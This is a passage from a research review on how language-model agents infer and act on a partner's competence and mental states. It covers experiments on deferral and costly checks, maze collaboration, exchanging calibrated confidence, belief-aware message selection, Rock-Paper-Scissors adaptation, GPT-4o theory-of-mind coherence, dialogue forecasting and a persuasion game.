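Other experiments give the observer a history that is easy to misread. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) defines a peer's "trust level" as how often it agreed with the observer in earlier rounds, not how often it was right. Agreement is useful evidence of a peer's competence if the observer is usually right, but if the observer is often wrong, a peer that shares its mistakes will look trustworthy.

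Conformity can also hide the evidence an observer needs. If an expert agent adopts the majority's answer instead of voicing its own, the other agents can't defer to its judgment. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) explains the success and failure of group discussion in terms of a single agent's accuracy and how often agents withhold disagreement.

### When a check is worth its cost

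An observer that doubts its partner can check instead of deferring or refusing. Chu and Huang tested such choices in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, test, help or take over. For each decision they calculated the action with the lowest expected total cost:

expected total cost = expected cost now + expected cost of the best later decisions, given what the action reveals

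The prompt stated the partner's odds, so these are not tests of inference from dialogue.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model made all three decisions correctly. Excess cost is how much more a model's choices cost than the best ones, as a percentage of the difference in cost between the best and worst available choices. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the best first action costs slightly more but reveals more about the partner.

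| Model | All three decisions right | Excess cost | Chose to learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.22% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.72% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.19% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 2.96% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.68% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 7.99% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.19% | 3 of 15 |

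The models rank differently depending on whether errors are counted or weighted by how serious they are. DeepSeek got all three decisions right less often than Gemini, but its mistakes were much less serious.

The models often tested partners needlessly. In 74 scenarios the observer could test one of two partners before work began, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to test. Sonnet tested in 29 of those 32 and Gemini in 26. The seven models ran 108 needless tests in total, and 61 of those would have been useless even if they had been free.

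A free test is useless when no result would change the decision. Suppose again that a wrong forecast costs $100 and making a correct one costs $30, and that the partner is equally likely to be 95% or 80% accurate. Accepting its forecast costs $5 on average if it is 95% accurate and $20 if it is 80% accurate. Both are less than $30, so learning the partner's accuracy saves nothing. If the partner is instead equally likely to be 95% or 50% accurate, accepting costs $5 or $50, an average of $27.50. An observer that knew the partner's accuracy would accept the forecast at 95% and make its own at 50%, at an average cost of $17.50. A test of the partner's accuracy is therefore worth up to $10.

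Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Haiku did so in 8 of 42 cases and Qwen in 5.

### Learning from ordinary work

An agent can learn as much about a partner by working with it as by testing it. In one scenario, the observer can follow one adviser's delivery route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.837 versus 1.860), but it shows only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which helps with later choices. Over all three decisions, following one adviser costs less (8.681 versus 9.282), but Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes.

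In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet bought the worthwhile explicit audit every time but never chose the ordinary work that would have given it as much information of the same kind.

Helping a partner involves a similar calculation about later decisions. In an assembly task, one partner was less reliable and stood to improve more from help, but later work depended more on the other. Sonnet helped the less reliable partner, which had an expected cost of 14.313, compared with 12.385 for helping the other.

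### Supplying exact probabilities

If such mistakes came from poor estimates, they should disappear in the 24 scenarios where Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities. The researchers compared decisions that followed the same events, with and without the probabilities. When given them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had got right without them. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

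Some errors disappeared, which suggests that poor estimates had contributed to them. But a model could still misuse the probabilities, because they did not cover each action's drawbacks or what it would reveal. The paper does not establish why new mistakes appeared. Each model also answered only once under each condition, so some errors may have appeared or disappeared because of ordinary variation between runs.

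### Adapting to a weaker partner

In conversation, an observer can adapt to its partner by taking the lead or changing how it explains things. This can go badly, as it did in Davidson and colleagues' maze experiments. Most of the 32 models they tested could at least partly solve the mazes alone, many even when the map was split into two halves. But almost all did worse when two copies of the same model each held one half and had to work together by talking.

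When partners differed in strength, their performance depended on who spoke first. Pairs of o3 and gpt-4.1-mini covered 77% of the route on average when o3 opened the conversation, but only 62% when gpt-4.1-mini did. In one conversation that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 adapted to its partner's weaker method. It partly copied gpt-4.1-mini's vague format, stopped trying to establish the whole map, and planned only the next few moves.

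One good opening message prevented much of this. In a test called relay inference, o3 wrote only the first message and a copy of the weaker model then took over. Results improved substantially, although o3 had seen only half the map and so could not have given away the solution. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. A capable agent that waits to assess its partner before taking the lead may therefore lose its best opportunity to help.

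A strong agent does not have to defer to a partner's mistaken objection. In one conversation, gemini-2.5-flash wrongly rejected a legal move by grok-3-mini and suggested going back. Grok-3-mini went over the shared map again and asked whether its partner agreed, and Gemini accepted the move. None of these experiments included questions about what the agents thought of each other, so the results do not show whether o3 had underestimated the difference in ability or had never considered it.

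### Making a partner's confidence usable

A partner's stated confidence can help an observer decide how far to adjust its own view. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show why with a small puzzle. Three hidden numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, determine the chance that "yes" is the right answer:

P(yes) = 0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

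Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Suppose b₁ is +1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. Alice cannot yet use the terms that contain b₂, so she puts the chance that "yes" is correct at 0.70. Bob lowers it to 0.55. If he tells her only that he would choose "yes", she learns nothing about b₂, because he would have chosen "yes" either way. If he tells her 0.55, she can work out that b₂ is −1 and lower her estimate to 0.45, which makes "no" the better answer. Exchanging only choices leads to the worse answer in a quarter of all cases.

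This works only if Alice can rely on Bob's number. In the maze task, Shi and colleagues had agents exchange either a proposed move or a probability for each move. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.4-nano. Exchanging probabilities worked only slightly better than exchanging proposed moves for GPT-4.1-mini, and no better for the other three models.

The researchers then trained a small program on 100 solved mazes to correct each model's stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, this at least doubled every model's average success rate. But much of the gain may have little to do with confidence, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule against moving up or left worked about as well as the trained correction, while for GPT-5 the trained correction did slightly better.

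Sending more information did not help. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano received their partner's full response, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% when working alone with the whole map.

### Choosing what to tell a partner

Choi and colleagues' senders gave weaker solvers more useful explanations when they knew the solver's name, but the model decided for itself how to use that knowledge. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, leave less to the model by letting an estimate of the partner's knowledge determine what it may talk about. The system has three steps:

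1. It starts with a list of facts that may matter in the conversation. The researchers supply this list.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each fact is to be true and how likely the partner is to know it.
3. The system selects facts that meet a condition, and a language model writes a message using them.

When the agents cooperate, a fact qualifies if

P(fact is true) ≥ 1 − ε and P(partner knows it) ≥ 1 − ε

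where ε is a small allowance for error. When they compete, the second condition becomes P(partner does not know it) ≥ 1 − ε.

The competitive test is a game in which a homeowner tries to steer a burglar towards the wrong container. With GPT-4.1-nano as the homeowner, the system raised the success rate from 52.7% to 73.3%. When random estimates replaced the network's, the rate was only 59.3%, so most of the gain depended on estimating what the burglar knew.

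In the cooperative test, two agents must find the one friend they have in common. GPT-4 succeeded 75.0% of the time without the system and 82.5% with it. MindDial, an earlier method that gives the model all its estimates without restricting how the model uses them, reached 76.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that estimating beliefs is not enough without a good way to use the estimates. The comparison only partly supports this, because the two methods may also differ in how accurate their estimates are.

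The benefits were uneven. GPT-3.5's success rate at finding the mutual friend rose from 10.7% to 41.1% with the system, but asking it to reason step by step alone gave 32.6%. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the system than without it. The network was about 90% accurate in these two games but only 74% accurate in a negotiation over camping supplies, where the agents' interests partly conflicted. The network estimates what a partner knows, not how competent the partner is, and it would need a different list of facts for each new task.

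Basing an agent's messages on an estimate also makes a bad estimate more harmful. With random estimates, GPT-4o-mini's success at finding the mutual friend fell from 68.8% to 33.3%, while GPT-4's stayed at about 75%.

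## Whether the inference is a theory of mind

Accuracy alone doesn't show that an observer has a theory of mind, because an observer can estimate its partner's abilities well without attributing any thoughts to it. The TRAVOS formula, for example, would work just as well on a simple machine that has no thoughts. Other observers may go by a model's name or by how polished its answers look.

A well-known test for children has the same problem. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket may have thought about what Sally believes. But *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the child may only have learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

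The two explanations make different predictions if a friend tells Sally about the move. An observer that tracks her beliefs will then expect her to go to the box, while one that follows the rule will still expect her to go to the basket. The first observer can also infer, if Sally goes straight to the box, that somebody probably told her about the move. And it can plan to send her to the box by telling her itself. Someone could extend the rule to cover each of these cases, so a convincing test needs situations that the observer is unlikely to have seen before.

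### Predicting "Rock" without playing "Paper"

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. After a few rounds of "Rock", the models could predict the next move, yet many kept choosing all three moves about equally often. The researchers coined the terms "literal theory of mind" for predicting a partner and "functional theory of mind" for adapting to it.

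They measured adaptation by regret, the reward a player loses by not playing the best response:

regret per round = (total reward of the best response − total reward obtained) / number of rounds

A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Always answering Rock with Paper earns 1 point a round, so its regret is 0. Choosing evenly among the three moves earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. The table includes a simple program that records past moves and rewards.

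| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played about as badly as a player choosing at random. Mixing moves evenly is a good defence against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it. However, it needlessly gives up points against an opponent who has made the same move fifty times.

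The high prediction scores may not reflect much understanding either. The models made their predictions by continuing the record of the game, and after a long run of "Rock" the next word is obvious. When Riemer and colleagues instead asked Mixtral to predict the next move, its accuracy fell to 59.6%, and to 33.5%, about the same as guessing, when it reasoned step by step first.

Poor play is also weak evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind. The researchers told Llama 3 70B its opponent's next move, so it had nothing left to infer, but its regret was still 0.238. Reminding it to maximise its reward lowered this to 0.153. This is a failure to use information, like the leveraging gap in teams that knew who their expert was. The researchers attribute much of this failure to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record.

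The DeepSeek model had the opposite pattern. It played better than its stated predictions would have allowed, so it can't have been relying on them. It adapted much less reliably to opponents whose moves depended on the previous round. Its regret against them was 0.906 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, compared with 0.224 for the table-keeping program, although it did very well in a coordination game. These models date from 2023 to early 2025. The DeepSeek model was the newest in the table and the best at adapting to a fixed opponent, so the failure with "Rock" may not be typical of later reasoning models.

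### Signatures of a causal model

Neither score shows what produces a prediction. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind has to be a single causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They looked for three signatures of such a model, which they call coherence, abstractness and consistency.

A coherent model of another person's mind combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. To test whether GPT-4o does this, the researchers gave it stories about a man in a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the man may be wrong about the contents. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. The man has a reason to walk to the basket only if he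 thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's answers fitted this reasoning better than simpler rules, including "he always opens the box", which gives the right answer 85% of the time.

An abstract model should work equally well when the setting changes. In a second set of stories, a man at a film festival can see one film in 5 minutes or another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. Every fruit story has an exact counterpart in this set, so the researchers expected GPT-4o's answers in the two settings to correlate almost perfectly. The correlation was 0.48 when GPT-4o predicted actions. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

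This comparison is not entirely clear, because walking 50 steps is a different kind of burden from waiting another 85 minutes. An observer with one good model might expect a man to cross a room for an orange but not to wait that long for a romance.

The consistency test avoids this problem by staying within one setting. If predictions and inferences come from the same model, Bayes' rule should connect them:

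P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

Suppose an observer expects a man who likes apples to open a box of apples 90% of the time, and a man who dislikes them to open it 30% of the time. If the observer starts out thinking he is equally likely to like or dislike apples, then seeing him open the box should raise its estimate that he likes them to 75%. An observer that answers 50% is not inferring his preference from the model it uses to predict his actions. The observer's answers don't have to be human-like to pass. One that expected people to approach fruit they disliked would pass if it also took approaching a fruit as a sign of disliking it.

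GPT-4o did badly on this test (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*). In the film stories, its direct inferences about desires correlated at 0.57 with the desires its predictions implied, but for beliefs the correlation was only 0.03. In the fruit stories there was no positive correlation. The belief inferences were fairly stable across settings but almost unrelated to the predictions.

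In a more lenient test, the researchers fed each inferred mental state back to GPT-4o and checked whether it then predicted the action it had just explained. In the film stories, it did so 81–89% of the time. The 2025 paper calls this agreement striking, while the 2026 paper counts it as a failure because it falls short of 100%. The test is easy to pass because there are only two actions and many mental states lead to each. Still, the result fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that the predictions and inferences are unrelated.

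All these results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the group tested in November 2024. The method needs the probabilities that a model gives to alternative words, and the researchers could not get these for Claude 3.5.

### Why a mental model might not matter

Riemer and colleagues define theory of mind by the problem it solves, which is responding well to a particular partner, and reject the idea that it requires an explicit model of the partner's mind. An observer could predict a partner just as well by relying on something that always accompanies the partner's beliefs, without representing the beliefs themselves. They add that in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, methods with and without an explicit model can express the same behaviours. On this view, researchers who search for a causal model are confusing the ability with one way of producing it.

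The strongest counterargument is that signs that usually accompany ability can stop being reliable. Muchovej and colleagues care about a causal model because it would justify confidence in situations far from the training data. An observer that has learned to treat hesitant wording as a sign of a wrong answer will do well until it meets a partner that gives wrong answers confidently.

But that is a prediction about performance, which researchers can test by changing the situation. If an observer kept making good predictions and choices through enough unfamiliar changes, the lack of a visible causal model would be a weak reason not to rely on that observer. The experiments so far have covered few such changes.

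### Forecasting what people say next

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. In the first task, a model read part of a conversation and chose the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it saw only a description of all six mental states and chose which of four continuations fitted them. The researchers call the second task functional theory of mind, but Riemer and colleagues require a model to adapt its own behaviour, and in this task it only predicts what other people will say.

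Guessing would score 25% on either task. The ranges below cover the three kinds of conversation.

| Model | Inferring mental states | Forecasting the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| Mistral 24B | 61–74% | 5–8% |

Scores far below 25% mean that something drew the models towards wrong answers. GPT-4o had written the options, and the wrong ones closely resembled the right one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose to 62–95%. The hard questions have defensible answers, since a professional counsellor answered all 20 in a sample correctly. A second expert, one of the paper's authors, got 16 right, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. However, the human checkers often disagreed about the forecasting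 questions, and the researchers discarded a third to two-thirds of them, depending on the type of conversation.

The inference scores also warrant caution. Three untrained people scored only 24–32% on the inference task, and when they were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong option. The researchers take this as a sign that the wrong options were well made. It could also mean that some of the official answers, which began as GPT-4o's inferences, are more obvious to language models than to people.

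Working agents can normally see the conversation. When it was restored, Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasting score on 100 questions rose from 27.9% to 65.0%, but GPT-5 still scored only 22.5%. Missing context therefore explains much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure but little of GPT-5's. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. The researchers ran its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on a side test in which the mental states no longer fitted any continuation, and it correctly chose "none of the above" 93–99% of the time.

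### Asking before persuading

In *DialToM*, the models only read about people. Moore and colleagues' 2025 persuasion game tests whether a player can find out what someone else knows and wants, and then use that information to change the person's choice. They call this planning theory of mind.

The player must persuade a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The target is a simple program that doesn't know four of these facts. Learning two particular facts would lead it to choose the player's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one. The player must therefore choose which facts to reveal, and it can't lie. In the "revealed" condition, the player sees the target's preferences and knowledge. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask about them, and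 the target answers truthfully but volunteers nothing.

The table shows how often players succeeded. The result for o3, a model from April 2025, comes from the follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The follow-up reused the 2025 results for people.

| Player | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
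| o3 | 6% | 65% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed at most 7.5% of the time. In the hidden condition, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions. The newer o3 also revealed more facts and asked fewer questions than people did. Over a whole game, it revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1.

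Moore and colleagues suggest that people use a causal model of the target while o3 relies on associations. They acknowledge other explanations, including limits on planning or memory and a target that behaves unlike a normal conversation partner. The 2025 study gives another reason to doubt their explanation. When o1-preview had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, it succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as when it could see everything. That version had only 20 games, so the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%, but even the lower figure is far above 18%. The model could use the target's answers once it had them, but it mostly lacked the tendency to ask.

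Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is part of theory of mind. That is reasonable, but failing to ask is a much narrower deficit than having no model of other minds. People scored 22% in the revealed condition, which also shows that a player can fail this game for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

The 2026 study then replaced the program with people acting out assigned preferences. In the hidden condition, o3 persuaded 51% of them and human players persuaded 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 2% of each group's conversations would have persuaded the original program. Influencing a partner is therefore poor evidence of understanding them, for people as well as for models.

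### Adding a theory-of-mind module

Developers can also instruct agents to think about one another. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) does this in a simulation where three agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts. The score is the districts' average health after each agent has taken seven turns.

In one version, each agent had to write down what it expected the others to do before choosing its own action. In another, it wrote down its beliefs about the situation, and a logic program checked them for contradictions. A third version combined the two. The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024, with mixed results. GPT-4o did well with or without the additions. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the predictions about others and got worse when the researchers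 added the belief check. Weaker models often predicted their teammates' actions wrongly and so coordinated poorly.

Even the improvements don't show that modelling teammates helped. Writing predictions gives an agent more room to reason about the task, and the study had no comparison in which agents wrote equally long notes about something else. It also didn't test whether wrong predictions would have worked as well, which the BEDA experiments tested by substituting random estimates. The agents had fixed roles and announced their plans in shared messages, so they had little to infer. Kostka and Chudziak report no formal significance tests.

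### What a model of competence would predict

All of these tests concern beliefs, desires and actions, and an observer could pass them without being able to judge a partner's skill. The reversal test described earlier does concern skill, but a program that only counts successes would pass it.

A model of competence has to include why a partner succeeds or fails. When the forecasting agent in the supply-chain example misread a bar chart, an observer that only counted errors would have recorded one more bad forecast. An observer that understood the cause would expect the agent to misread charts in other work, such as a transport budget, but not to make mistakes when the same sales figures came in a table.

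An experiment could separate these possibilities with two partners that write in the same style and have each answered 12 of 20 questions correctly. Partner A got every question with a chart wrong and every other question right, while partner B's mistakes followed no pattern. The TRAVOS formula gives both partners a score of 0.59. An observer that noticed the pattern would trust A with text but not with charts. That wouldn't prove the observer had a causal model, because a memory that gives more weight to similar past questions, like Feng and colleagues', could do the same.

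The decisive step would be to change the cause of A's failures without giving the observer new results. The researchers could tell the observer that both partners will now receive the numbers behind every chart as text. If the observer has inferred why A failed, its estimate for A on those questions should rise sharply and its estimate for B should hardly move. Telling it that A now has a faster internet connection should make no difference. A memory of past results can't produce this pattern, because the results haven't changed.

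The consistency test would also work for competence. The observer would first estimate how likely a skilled partner and an unskilled one are to answer a certain question correctly. It would then see a partner's answer and estimate how likely that partner is to be skilled. Bayes' rule should connect the two estimates.

An observer's choice of questions would provide further evidence of whether it models competence. If a skilled partner would get a question right 95% of the time and an unskilled one 90% of the time, a right answer raises the probability that the partner is skilled from 50% to only 51%. If the rates are 80% and 20%, a right answer raises it to 80%. An observer that models competence should prefer the second question without a prompt telling it to ask.
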